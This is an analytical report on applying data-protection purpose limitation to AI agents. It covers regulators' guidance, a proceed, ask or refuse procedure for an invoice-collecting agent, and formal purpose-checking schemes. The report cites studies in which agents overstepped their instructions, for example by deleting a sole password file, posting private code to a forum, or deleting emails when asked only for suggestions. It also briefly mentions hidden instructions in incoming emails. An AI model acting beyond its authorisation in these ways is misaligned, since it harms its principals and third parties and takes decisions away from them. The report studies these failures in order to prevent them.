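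A company developing generative AI, which produces text or images, typically collects data from the web and trains a core model on it. It may then adapt the model with more specialised data (fine-tuning) and build an application such as a chatbot. The UK regulator, the ICO, took the view in a 2024 consultation document, *Generative AI second call for evidence*, that developing a model and developing an application based on it are different purposes, even if the same company does both. Collecting the web data may be another separate purpose.

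The ICO's reason was that the same model can end up answering customers' emails or drafting contracts, and a developer that treats these uses as one purpose can't work out which data it needs for each or what to tell the people whose data it uses. A developer might need old customer emails to fine-tune an application that answers customers' emails, but that wouldn't explain why the core model needed somebody's posts on a health forum.

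The ICO warned that a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" would make it hard for a developer to show why it needs particular types of personal data. But it accepted that purposes are harder to define early in development, because many developers want a general-purpose model and don't yet know what people will use it for. It asked developers to consider what the model will be able to do and what kinds of applications could result. This seems less demanding than the Article 29 Working Party's requirement that a purpose be detailed enough to show what processing it excludes, because a developer could list many likely functions of a model and still exclude almost nothing.

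Training data are expensive, so developers often want to reuse them for another model. The ICO said developers must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and that a key factor is what people reasonably expected when the processing began. The check is easier for a company that deals directly with those people. Others could run publicity campaigns, publish prominent privacy information or anonymise the data. If the purposes are incompatible, the ICO wrote, the developer must establish "a new, separate purpose". Presumably the developer would also need consent or a law that permits the use.

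The whole consultation series drew responses from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public. According to the law firm Edwin Coe's *The Law and AI*, respondents disagreed about what counts as a specified purpose for training, and the ICO was considering further guidance. In its response that December, the ICO (2024) kept its position on purpose limitation. Many developers had argued that they processed personal data only incidentally, but the ICO replied that the law still applies. It also rejected the idea that people can be assumed to expect a practice because it is common in the industry, particularly if a developer trains a model on data that someone provided years earlier for a different purpose. Soon afterwards, the CJEU also gave little weight to common practice in the French railway case.

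### The ICO on tasks that are hard to specify

The ICO published a report on agents in January 2026, which it described as its "early thoughts". One new risk it identified was that organisations would define their purposes too broadly, to leave room for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. In its announcement, reproduced in WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*, the ICO called this "purpose creep".

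The ICO report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* explains why an organisation that can't predict what its agent will do may prefer a purpose that covers everything. A programmer has to set out the steps of a task in detail, but people can describe a task to a language model much more loosely. As agents become more independent, learn more and work in less predictable surroundings, it gets harder to specify fully what the user wants.

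The ICO applied the existing rules. An organisation must have a clear purpose for each stage, including for the information an agent collects while running. Once it has defined the purpose, it can work out what type and amount of personal data the agent needs. That order suits the overdue invoices reasonably well. It is harder to follow if the owner asks an agent to find out why the firm is losing customers, because nobody knows which data are relevant until the agent has looked at some of them.

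The people and organisations the ICO consulted disagreed about how to deal with this. Many wanted users to choose at the outset which information and systems an agent may access for a specific purpose, and some suggested expanding access as the agent proves reliable. Others favoured wider access from the start, because context helps an agent perform better. The ICO accepted that too little access would limit what agents can do, but said organisations shouldn't give them information "just because it might be useful in the future". The firm therefore couldn't connect its agent to every salesperson's notes in case one of them explains a late payment.

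The ICO also warned that more capable agents might find new uses for personal data on their own. They could seek out information without the person's knowledge, or reuse data that the organisation collected for another purpose. For example, an agent collecting a pharmacy customer's debt might infer from the unpaid invoice that the customer is seriously ill, and write a more insistent reminder because of it. Health data have special protection even if the task doesn't require them. The ICO told organisations to assess whether their agent could make such inferences, and either meet the stricter conditions for using the inferences or consider technical measures to prevent them.

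The organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for what the agent does. The ICO pointed out that organisations may not fully control an agent's behaviour, but they do decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. It did not explain how to judge whether a particular use of data that the agent came up with is compatible with the original purpose. In May, the ICO (2026) said it would work on dedicated guidance on agents in 2026/27.

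### The Spanish comparison with a clerk

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published the most detailed of these documents in February 2026. It warned that the mere mention of an AI agent can create a "technological fog", and suggested first imagining people or outside companies doing the same work. In its example, an agent arranges a business trip, which an office assistant or a travel agency could also do. The AEPD would analyse the purpose, the legal ground and the amount of data in the same way in each case, including how the assistant, agency or agent found out about the trip.

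On this view, an agent is a means of processing data, and using one is "not a purpose in itself". An employer that lets an agent read its staff's calendars, for example, must justify the access by the need to arrange trips, not by the agent's need for the calendars in order to work.

If an agent replaces a clerk and consults the same services, the AEPD considers the processing to be the same, so the organisation doesn't need a new legal ground. The agent might even reduce processing, because websites that would have tracked the clerk with cookies may be unable to build a profile from the agent's visits. But depending on how the organisation sets it up, an agent can also bring in more recipients, more kinds of data, more people's data and new purposes, so the organisation has to review an existing activity when it introduces an agent. It must also inform people before using data it already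 holds about them for a new purpose.

The comparison works well for the reminder emails, which a bookkeeper would have sent to the same addresses. It is less convincing for the search through old correspondence, because an agent could read every email in a mailbox where a bookkeeper would read only a handful. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered this kind of difference important enough to require a separate justification for automated police analysis. The AEPD addressed it mainly through data minimisation, telling organisations to configure agents so that they don't rely on "brute force" processing of large volumes of data.

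In the AEPD's example of minimisation, an organisation needs to know whether one of its employees is on the guest list for an event. Downloading the list would reveal who else is coming. The organisation could instead ask the organiser about the employee, or use a "zero-knowledge" method, which can confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it. The AEPD didn't specify whether a person or an agent does the checking, because the result depends on how the organisation designs the work and what instructions it gives.

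Minimisation also applies to each operation within a task. An agent that replies to emails can check the grammar without knowing the recipient's name, and can send the reply without analysing its text. The invoice agent could work out which payments are late from dates and amounts alone, and look up a customer's name only when it writes the reminder.

### What an agent may remember

An agent's working memory lets it use what it learned earlier. The AEPD described two extremes for organising this memory. An organisation can put everything in a single store and let the agent pick out what it needs, or divide the memory by activity, case and user. The AEPD wanted separation at least between different activities. Otherwise an agent might, for example, enter a password that someone supplied for one purpose when a website requests a password in another context.

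The AEPD gave the example of an agent that handles customer complaints and stores them to give better answers in future. The organisation has to ask whether the agent needs to remember past customers' personal data, and what would justify using those data in someone else's case. If all the cases are stored together, a later customer might also manipulate the agent with carefully worded messages into revealing details about earlier customers. The invoice agent could remember that customers often pay once they have seen proof of delivery, but it doesn't need to remember which customers did.

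If an organisation uses one language model for several activities, the model's logs can combine information about people from all of them. The AEPD advised keeping little more in those logs than the origin and type of each request, and recording the contents separately for each activity. It also suggested strict retention periods and a way to switch off long-term memory, which it distinguished from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored.

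### Permitted services and human approval

The AEPD recommended that organisations keep a catalogue of the services an agent may call, recording how reliable each one is and what it is suitable for. The catalogue also stops an agent from calling services that don't exist. Access can be limited further for each activity. For example, an agent that answers questions about regulations doesn't need the web if the organisation gives it an up-to-date collection of the texts.

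Organisations should also decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. The table shows the AEPD's main categories and how they might apply to the invoices.

| Kind of action | AEPD's examples | Possible equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | Editing sensitive data, creating legal liability | Threatening to sue |
| Irreversible | Deleting data permanently, sending messages, making payments | Emailing a reminder |
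| Unusual | Opening a database outside the agent's area of work | Opening staff records |
| Limits the user sets | Purchases above a certain amount | Discounts above a certain percentage |

Taken literally, the category of irreversible actions includes every reminder, so the owner would have to approve each one, which would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. But the AEPD said that the criteria "may include" this category, so the firm could let the agent send routine reminders and require approval for anything else. For reversible actions, such as changes to a customer's record, the AEPD suggested considering a way to undo them.

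The AEPD also described a security guideline, the "Rule of 2". Without human supervision, an agent should do at most two of three things: process information from untrusted sources, access sensitive information, and act automatically. The invoice agent could easily do all three, because it reads emails from outsiders, which may contain hidden instructions, can see the firm's accounts, and sends messages. The firm could have someone approve the messages or cut off the agent's access to sensitive records. The AEPD called the rule a minimum threshold that is mainly about security, and said data protection requires more.

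Supervision works only if the supervisor has the authority, information and time to overrule the agent. The AEPD added that organisations shouldn't blame a supervisor for failures caused by the system's design.

### Hong Kong's stricter starting point

In August, Hong Kong's PCPD gave much of the same advice in *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI* (2026), but under a law with a stricter rule on new purposes. Agents combine personal data from several sources, and some providers use the data to train language models. The PCPD warned that this could lead to "function creep", the use of data for unrelated purposes, which the law allows only with consent.

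The PCPD therefore told organisations to clearly define the purposes for which an agent will collect and process data, and when a person must oversee the agent. It said they should "ringfence" the information and systems that the agent may access for a specific purpose, and set maximum retention periods for its conversation histories and long-term memory. It also said a person should keep the final say over actions such as sending personal data to third parties, permanently deleting that data or changing system settings.

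The AEPD left out private individuals who use agents at home, but the PCPD applied several of its recommendations to them, including the rule on new purposes. A person in Hong Kong who lets an agent organise a birthday party would have to make sure it didn't use the guests' phone numbers for something unrelated.

### Private messages as training data

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead authority under the GDPR. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how the DPC talks to these companies about new AI products before they launch. These talks are voluntary and separate from the DPC's formal inquiries.

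On 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) announced the results of several weeks of such talks about AI agents. Several companies, which it didn't name, had planned to train their models on data from private messages obtained when people connected an agent or similar tool to their email or messaging accounts. The DPC told the companies that this would breach the GDPR and seriously invade people's privacy, including that of people who don't use the tools. The companies committed not to do it, and the DPC said it would take further action if necessary.

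Suppose a customer emails the firm to explain that she can't pay her invoice until her divorce is settled, and the firm's agent reads the email to decide what to do. If the agent's supplier then uses the email to train a model, the purpose changes from dealing with one debt to improving a product. The supplier is the firm's processor while it helps with the invoices, but it becomes a controller when it pursues a purpose of its own, like the payroll company that uses salary records to sell loans.

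The factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR mostly count against the supplier. It could argue that training helps the agent handle invoices better, much as Digi's tests helped Digi maintain its service. But Digi was correcting errors that could affect the subscribers whose data it copied, while the customer who wrote the email gets nothing from the training. She wrote to the firm in confidence and may not know that it uses an agent. Her email concerns her marriage, and the Working Party counted the content of communications as sensitive. The consequences are also hard to reverse, because a model may retain training data that someone can later extract, as the ICO noted in 2024.

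The owner's consent wouldn't solve this, because an owner who accepts training in the agent's settings can agree only to the use of their own data, not the customer's. The DPC was particularly concerned about people who write to someone who uses an agent and probably don't know it can read their messages. It also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training, but people who don't know about the training can't do that.

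The DPC's statement doesn't describe the plans as a change of purpose, mention purpose limitation or compatibility, or identify the provision that the training would breach. One possible reason is that a company could announce from the outset that it collects messages both to run the agent and to train its models, and then claim that the purpose never changed. The Working Party's example of the bank suggests that listing an extra purpose doesn't by itself permit it, so the company would still need a legal ground for the training. The DPC's emphasis on intrusion would also be relevant to whether the company has one.

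The statement concerns training on private communications, not on everything an agent reads. The DPC treated specially protected data, such as health data, separately. Companies may use such data for training only if they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have committed not to use it, and talks were continuing. The DPC didn't say how the same reasoning would apply to a company's stock lists or an employee's calendar.

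### Where the guidance stops

The British, Spanish and Hong Kong authorities would all advise the firm to choose the agent's access to suit a stated purpose, and to limit what the agent remembers and for how long. Training a model on the data needs its own justification, and the Irish authority has ruled it out for private messages. None of this has the force of a judgment. The AEPD called its guide an introductory study, the PCPD said its guidance was for general reference only, and the Irish statement records commitments that the companies made without a formal decision.

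The guidance is much less useful when a step involves no personal data. The AEPD expressly excluded agents in organisations that don't process any, and gave the example of a system of several agents that check unusual movements in the prices of American shares. If such an agent misread its task and sold the shares, the loss could be very large, but the guide wouldn't apply. The guide covers the invoice agent's use of personal data, but it has little bearing on steps such as offering a discount to a limited company.

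Some of the recommended controls would still be useful for these steps. The AEPD's approval points include payments and actions that create legal liability, and the ICO mentioned agents that need permission for purchases above a certain amount. But these controls depend on the size or type of an action, not on whether it serves the principal's purpose. An agent might offer a 2% discount that falls below any limit the owner set but that the owner never meant to offer.

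## Turning the legal tests into rules for an agent's actions

A rule that covered every step the invoice agent might take, including steps that involve no personal data, would have to judge each one by the purpose of the task. The argument that data protection law can supply such a rule has four premises:

1. A task purpose, like a purpose for collecting data, leaves most later acts unlisted.
2. The factors that courts and authorities use to judge uses of data also make sense for actions in general.
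3. People or models can apply those factors predictably enough to rely on the answers.
4. The agent cannot rewrite its own purpose.

If all four are true, the law can supply working rules for agents.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe three ways to borrow from law: designing AI systems to obey legal rules, giving them methods of legal interpretation, and copying legal structures that solve similar problems between people, such as agency law and a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. Applying purpose limitation to an agent's steps would be an example of the third. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that legal theory and AI alignment use similar tools because both specify rules in language and then have to interpret them.

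### The legal elements, restated for steps

The legal tests contain seven elements that an agent could apply to a step. The restatement below is this report's own and is not law, although several parts resemble published proposals for agents.

To test for a close link, the agent has to identify what the step would achieve and judge whether that has a specific and logical connection to the task's purpose. Usefulness isn't enough. For example, the agent could get an invoice paid by lending the customer the money, but the owner wanted to collect a debt, not create another one. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, also aim for every action to have a justification based on its purpose. In their system, a language model writes rules for each task and gives a reason for each rule. For an agent answering urgent work emails, it forbids deleting emails because the task doesn't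 involve that.

Under the GDPR, reasonable expectations are the data subject's. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025), which restates the compatibility test for software that controls access to data, keeps the focus on the data subject. An agent's step can also surprise its principal, so the agent has to consider what both the principal and the people affected by the step expect. The firm's past practice is good evidence of what its owner expects, and its statements to customers are good evidence of what the customers expect.

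Sensitivity extends beyond health records and private messages to anything valuable or hard to replace, such as money, passwords and legal rights. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. One file holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four agent products tested deleted it. Losing that file would be a disaster even if it contained no personal data.

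Consequences for others include cost, distress and the loss of a service, and they matter more if nobody can undo them. A message can also reveal more than its sender intended. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design for agents that predict what recipients will learn, describes three ways this happens. The message may contain the secret or needless detail, reach too many people, or leave out the secret but give enough context for someone to work it out. Asking a customer's colleague to "have her call our accounts department" could reveal a debt without mentioning it.

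Safeguards are limits on how the agent carries out a step. It could save an email as a draft, notify a customer, or make a change the owner can reverse. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses drafts as a safeguard for some risky actions that fit the user's request.

The necessity test applies to an agent's actions almost unchanged. The agent considers whether a less intrusive step would work about as well. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber recommends that organisations decide whether an agent needs each field of data before they deploy it. For example, she asks whether a purchasing agent needs a supplier's entire litigation files or just a risk score.

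Finally, access expires when the task no longer requires it. Webber would revoke it as soon as the purpose is fulfilled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's permissions to its current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything outside it. Organisations rarely limit employees' permissions this way, because nobody could reset them for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can do this for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and it can work out the permissions at that moment. For steps other than data access, expiry means stopping anything the agent started, such as a weekly reminder to a customer who has since paid.

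### Would the principal grant it afresh?

Germany's fresh-collection test can be applied to access an agent already has by asking whether the principal would grant that access if the agent requested it now for this step. The firm's agent may be able to open payslips because they are in the same accounting system as the invoices. If it asked the owner whether it could read them to find out which employee had dealt with a customer, the owner would probably tell it to look at the invoice instead.

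Applying the test to an agent changes it. The German court asks what the constitution would allow, and an official can't waive the answer. The agent instead predicts what its owner would agree to, and an owner who is desperate for cash might agree to almost anything. The agent's test therefore protects the owner from the agent, but customers' protection from the owner has to come from the other elements and from the law itself.

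Zhu and Wang have published the closest equivalent. Suppose a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. Their system first grants permission to read and summarise records. It grants permission to delete only after the user has chosen a record and confirmed the deletion. Having the user answer the question is slower than letting the agent predict the answer, but more reliable.

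### A procedure that ends in proceed, ask or refuse

An agent could combine the elements as follows:

1. Describe what the step itself would achieve, without relying on the overall goal.
2. Refuse if the principal has forbidden the step, if it is unlawful, or if it would override rights that the principal can't waive.
3. Look for a less intrusive step that would work about as well. If there is one, start again with that step.
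4. Judge how closely the step relates to the task purpose, and whether the principal would grant the necessary access or power afresh.
5. Judge whether the people affected could reasonably expect the step, how sensitive the things it touches are, and how serious the consequences would be after any safeguards.
6. Proceed if the answers are clearly favourable. Refuse if the step has no real connection to the task, or would seriously harm someone without a good reason. Otherwise, ask the principal.
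7. After proceeding, delete any copies and give up any access that the remaining work doesn't require.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) uses almost the same three outcomes for shopping agents: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes asking for permission from asking for a fact, such as which of two customers called Anna Berg owes the money.

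The order of the steps, the question based on the German test, and the use of the compatibility factors for money, contracts and services are all new. The procedure as a whole is untested.

### Four steps in collecting one debt

Suppose the firm maintains heating systems, and Anna Berg, a sole trader who runs a café, owes it €600. She is about to open a second café with a business partner who has nothing to do with the debt. The agent, told only to "get our overdue invoices paid", considers four steps.

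| | Read the ledger | Use her purchase history to guess when she has cash | Tell her business partner | Suspend her maintenance service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close link to the task? | Yes | Contestable | Weak | Yes |
| Would the owner grant it afresh? | Yes | Contestable | Almost certainly not | Contestable |
| Could she expect it? | Yes | Probably not | No | Depends on the contract |
| What does it touch? | Business records | Her finances | Her reputation | Her heating |
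| Possible harm | Slight | Contestable | Serious and hard to undo | Serious in winter |
| Less intrusive option | Read only unpaid invoices | Ask when she can pay | Remind her directly | Warn her first |
| Result | Proceed | Use the alternative | Refuse | Ask, if the contract allows it |

The ledger is the easy case because the agent can't find the overdue invoices without it, so the only question is how much of it to read. *Agentic AI* (2025), a report from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by companies, warns that agents may pull full customer records when they need only a small part. The invoice agent can filter the ledger for unpaid invoices without reading the entries for payments to staff.

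The agent's use of Anna's purchase history is harder to judge. She usually orders spare parts in the first week of the month, so the agent guesses that she has money then. The firm holds the order records legitimately, and a reminder when she can pay might even suit her. But she placed the orders to get parts, and the agent is using them to infer her financial position, which the Centre for Information Policy Leadership lists as a privacy risk.

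The agent can avoid having to resolve this by asking the debtor when she will be able to pay. If she doesn't reply, it should ask the owner before using the history, though the owner's approval wouldn't settle whether data protection law allows that use. If the debtor were a limited company, the guess might involve no personal data, and many owners would regard it as ordinary credit control.

Telling Anna's business partner about the debt might well get it paid, but it would work by embarrassing her. She couldn't expect the message, the agent can't take it back, and the agent could remind her directly instead. The owner's consent wouldn't make telling the partner acceptable. If the partner were jointly liable, he would be a debtor too, and a reminder to him would be routine. The agent therefore has to know who owes the money before it writes to anyone.

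Suspending the service is different because it may involve hardly any new use of personal data. If the contract doesn't allow suspension, the agent should refuse. If it does, suspension is a recognised response to late payment and is closely linked to the task, but the owner might still prefer to keep a customer who is about to open a second café. A heating failure in January could also close the café and send its staff home. Reasonable owners would decide differently, so the agent should ask a specific question: "May I warn Anna Berg that we'll suspend her maintenance on 1 March if she hasn't paid?"

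### Does a task leave its steps open in the same way?

The premise that a task leaves most acts unlisted is well supported. Berrick (2025), in *Minding Mindful Machines*, observes that users may name the task, but neither they nor the agent's designers specify how to do it. An agent asked to project six months of sales may decide that it needs figures from the last two years, and search other documents if those figures are missing or wrong. *Overeager Coding Agents* adds that users rarely list what is off-limits either, so the agent has to infer it.

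Purpose limitation restricts what a controller may do with data but doesn't require it to find new uses, whereas an agent that does nothing has failed at its task. Caution mostly means a missed opportunity for the controller, but it may leave the agent's owner with unpaid invoices. The procedure therefore needs an option between proceeding and refusing.

The comparison also works only for individual tasks. According to *Sapien* (2026), a design for controlling agents, the only purpose anyone can fix in advance for a general-purpose agent is to do what the user asks. That is too broad to produce useful rules. A general rule about sending money would either allow theft or block legitimate refunds. A payment that is proper in one task would be theft if the user had only asked for an inbox summary. The owner's instruction about invoices must therefore be the purpose of that task, not of everything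 the agent does for the firm.

### Whose expectations count?

Purpose limitation exists to protect data subjects, often against the controller, whereas a task's purpose belongs to the principal, whom the agent is supposed to serve. A test that counted only the owner's expectations would let the agent treat Anna however the owner liked, while one that counted only Anna's would not stop the agent from giving away the firm's money.

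*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that when several parties set non-negotiable limits, the agent may do only what falls within all of them, and may not settle a conflict by quietly averaging them. Anna's right to keep her debt private would then block the message to her business partner, however much the owner wanted to send it.

This works for rights but not for wishes. Many late payers would rather not get a reminder, and an agent that gave them a veto could never collect a debt. The test is whether someone who buys on credit could reasonably expect a reminder, and she could. But most of the difficult cases then depend on what counts as reasonable, and the answer isn't obvious for the purchase history.

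Purpose may also be too narrow a concept. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) points out that it doesn't map perfectly onto contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the context it came from. *PrivacyFlow* summarises a flow in this theory as having a sender, a recipient, a data subject, a type of information and terms on which people may pass it on. A reminder to Anna and a message to her business partner have the same ultimate purpose and contain the same information. They differ mainly in their recipient, which an agent could easily overlook if it considered only the purpose.

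Contextual integrity is also difficult to apply to agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may turn a single instruction into actions across several services, which makes the relevant contexts and norms hard to identify in advance.

### The right end by the wrong means

Most of the court disputes concerned what someone wanted data for, but agents often take a wrong step toward the right goal. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They tested four models on these tasks, using three agent software frameworks. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of all 6,864 runs and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task.

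In one of those tasks, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the principal's account. The necessity test in data protection law can deal with mistakes like this, because the agent could have read the forum without posting.

The law is less helpful if the agent picks the wrong object. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Ambiguous tasks caused much of the problem, and without them the figure was 4.1%. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. Either would fit the purpose, and forwarding one is no more intrusive than forwarding the other, so the agent needs to ask which one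 the user means.

Some errors of means cause no obvious harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived some emails and deleted a few promotional ones. The fresh-grant question handles this case better than a test based only on consequences, which might excuse the agent. Emily asked for suggestions and had kept the decision for herself. In matched tasks, agents overstepped at similar rates whether the unauthorised action was directly harmful (17.9%) or not (20.8%).

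### How predictably people and models answer

People often disagree about what an agent may do without asking. Pochampally had three computer science students judge 156 short scenarios. Their agreement was 0.54 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses it should choose, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study in which 203 American adults set permissions for an imaginary personal assistant. Few requests got the same answer from everyone, and the same person might share their location with one app but not another.

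One person's answers may be easier to predict. Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen people to act as shoppers and say how far an agent could go. The participants disagreed with each other, but a simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79. What it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. An agent might therefore learn from the owner's past decisions which discounts to offer, but approvals of discounts would probably be little help in deciding whether to suspend a heating service, and even less help in judging what customers can reasonably expect.

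Pochampally also tested ten models on the same scenarios. If the user hadn't asked for an action, the models were far less willing to take it, whereas slightly more than half of the students' votes still favoured acting. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to the models, which is worrying for a step like telling the business partner. Every model paused to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

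Asking seems to go with better behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the principal before finishing, and in 21.6% of those in which they didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, since an agent that recognises a boundary may be more likely both to ask and to respect it.

Models do much better with explicit rules. The three that Pochampally tested on written policies correctly chose whether to act or ask at least 97% of the time. An owner who writes "don't contact anyone else about the debt" can therefore rely on the agent more than one who expects it to weigh the compatibility factors. When no rule covers a step, those factors may be most useful for deciding when to ask.

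Better drafting can reduce disagreement. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical injury as harm, or might also count damage to someone's reputation. They found that rewriting ambiguous rules, or telling models how to interpret them, made the models' judgements more consistent on 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations. A developer could clarify "close link" in the same way, for example by specifying that a step qualifies only if a bookkeeper doing the same job would ordinarily take it.

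Consistent answers can still be wrong, or hide a real dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The model's answer presented one reading as fact and left out the rival readings that mattered to the case. National authorities once applied different compatibility tests, and might still disagree about Anna's purchase history. An agent that asks the owner about it should say that the answer is uncertain, even if it recommends one.

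### Who writes the purpose?

The premise that an agent can't rewrite its purpose is the least secure of the four. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership expects that agents "may need to evolve their goals in real time". It wants the law to accept purposes broad enough for this, as long as the use of data still reflects people's reasonable expectations. But if the stated purpose is broad enough to cover a changed goal, there is nothing fixed to compare a new step with.

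*Mind The Gap* (2026), by contrast, criticises the ICO for worrying that an agent's purposes could be too wide. It argues that the developer's instructions and the available tools strictly bind the agent, so if the agent reads more personal data than it needs, the developer has failed to restrict its access. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but an agent's tools may let it do things that its task does not permit.

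It is safer for developers to treat the premise as a requirement they have to build in. In Zhu and Wang's system, authority comes only from the user's request. Attachments, web pages and the agent's earlier output can't add to it, and the system's reading of the request can narrow the agent's existing permissions but never widen them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* applies a similar rule to learning, allowing an agent to learn to act better within its limits but not to change them.

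Even when the task's purpose is fixed, the agent still describes its own steps, and it could describe them as broadly as Digi described the purpose of its test database. An authority or court can disregard a broad description, but an agent working alone would be judging its own descriptions. A person or a separate program would have to compare them with what the agent does.

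## Attempts to define purpose so that a computer can check it

A program that checked an agent's description of its own steps would need a definition of purpose precise enough to compute. Computer scientists have worked on such definitions for more than twenty years, mostly for company databases and hospital records.

### A tree of purposes

Ordinary access control depends on who wants which file, whereas a privacy policy mostly concerns what the data are for. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) therefore proposes that an organisation arrange its purposes in a tree, with general purposes at the top and specific ones below. The organisation then attaches a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited purposes to the data. Each request includes a purpose from the tree, and the database checks it against both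 lists.

The firm with the overdue invoices might use this tree:

- Running the business
  - Deliveries
  - Getting paid
    - Reminders
    - Outside collection
  - Marketing

Suppose the firm allows using a customer's email address for "deliveries" and "getting paid". It prohibits "outside collection" because it has promised not to give the address to a debt collection agency. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything below and above it, and a prohibition overrides a permission.

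| Purpose of the request | On or below an allowed purpose? | Ruled out by the prohibition? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Yes | No | Released |
| Reminders | Yes | No | Released |
| Outside collection | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Getting paid | Yes | Yes, because it includes outside collection | Refused |
| Marketing | No | No | Refused |

The check rejects a request for "getting paid", even though that purpose is on the allowed list, because it includes sending the address to an agency. Whoever wants the address has to name a more specific purpose. This would stop an agent from describing its purpose as broadly as Digi did. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021) uses a looser rule, which checks only the requested purpose and the purposes above it. A request for "getting paid" would then succeed, and the rule would not prevent the agent from passing the address on.

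Byun and colleagues encode each purpose as a string of ones and zeros, so a computer can quickly compare a request with the lists using only two elementary operations. An organisation can attach the lists to a whole table, a column, one customer's record or a single entry, so individual customers can opt out of particular uses.

The tree handles compatibility less well. If the firm allows a mobile number only for "deliveries", the database will not release it for a reminder call, even if the call would be compatible under the factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* describes a later design in which a configuration file records which purposes are compatible. The computer can then look up the answer, but only because somebody has already applied the legal test and entered the result.

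The system also has to find out what a request is really for. Byun and colleagues considered registering each program with a purpose, or inferring the purpose from the circumstances, such as an employee in the shipping department asking for an address during office hours. They chose to have users state their purpose, and acknowledged that this requires complete trust in the users. An agent that enters "reminders" as its purpose would get the email address whatever it planned to do with it.

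### Purpose as part of a plan

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing objected that earlier systems relied on someone's intuition to label actions with purposes. They instead defined an action as being for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that best achieves that purpose.

In the main example, a hospital doctor sends a patient's record to a private practice he owns, which analyses X-rays. Hospital policy allows this only for treatment, but the doctor also stands to profit. An auditor would want to know whether the analysis was relevant to the patient's condition and whether there was a better option.

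To make such questions computable, Tschantz and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning when outcomes are uncertain. It consists of:

- states, which describe the situation, such as "X-ray taken, diagnosis unclear";
- actions available in each state, such as sending the record;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state;
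- rewards, numbers that measure how much an action in a given state serves the purpose;
- a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones.

A plan specifies an action for every state. The best plan has the highest expected total reward, which satisfies this equation for each state s:

V(s) = the maximum, over all actions a, of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

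Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the sum adds up the values of the possible next states s′, each multiplied by its probability.

In the example, a diagnosis is worth 12. The X-ray has a 90% chance of being clear enough for the doctor to make one immediately. If it isn't, he can send it to his practice, whose test works 80% of the time. The best plan for treatment is to send only unclear X-rays, because sending a clear one would delay the diagnosis by a step. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, the delay would reduce the value of the diagnosis from 10.8 to about 9.7.

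Discounting doesn't exclude every pointless action. If the doctor sends the record after making the diagnosis, he loses nothing, so in an ordinary Markov decision process this plan is as good as not sending it. Tschantz and colleagues therefore added an option to stop, and excluded any plan that ties for best but continues with actions that contribute nothing.

The test for redundant actions is weaker than a test of necessity. If a specialist's opinion and a scan would each be enough for a diagnosis, neither is necessary, but whichever the doctor chooses is still for the purpose. An action can also be for a purpose it fails to achieve. A scan that finds nothing may still have been part of the best plan for treating the patient.

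### How an auditor checks a log

Privacy policies contain two kinds of rule about purpose. An "only for" rule permits an action for certain purposes and no others, while a "not for" rule forbids it for a particular purpose.

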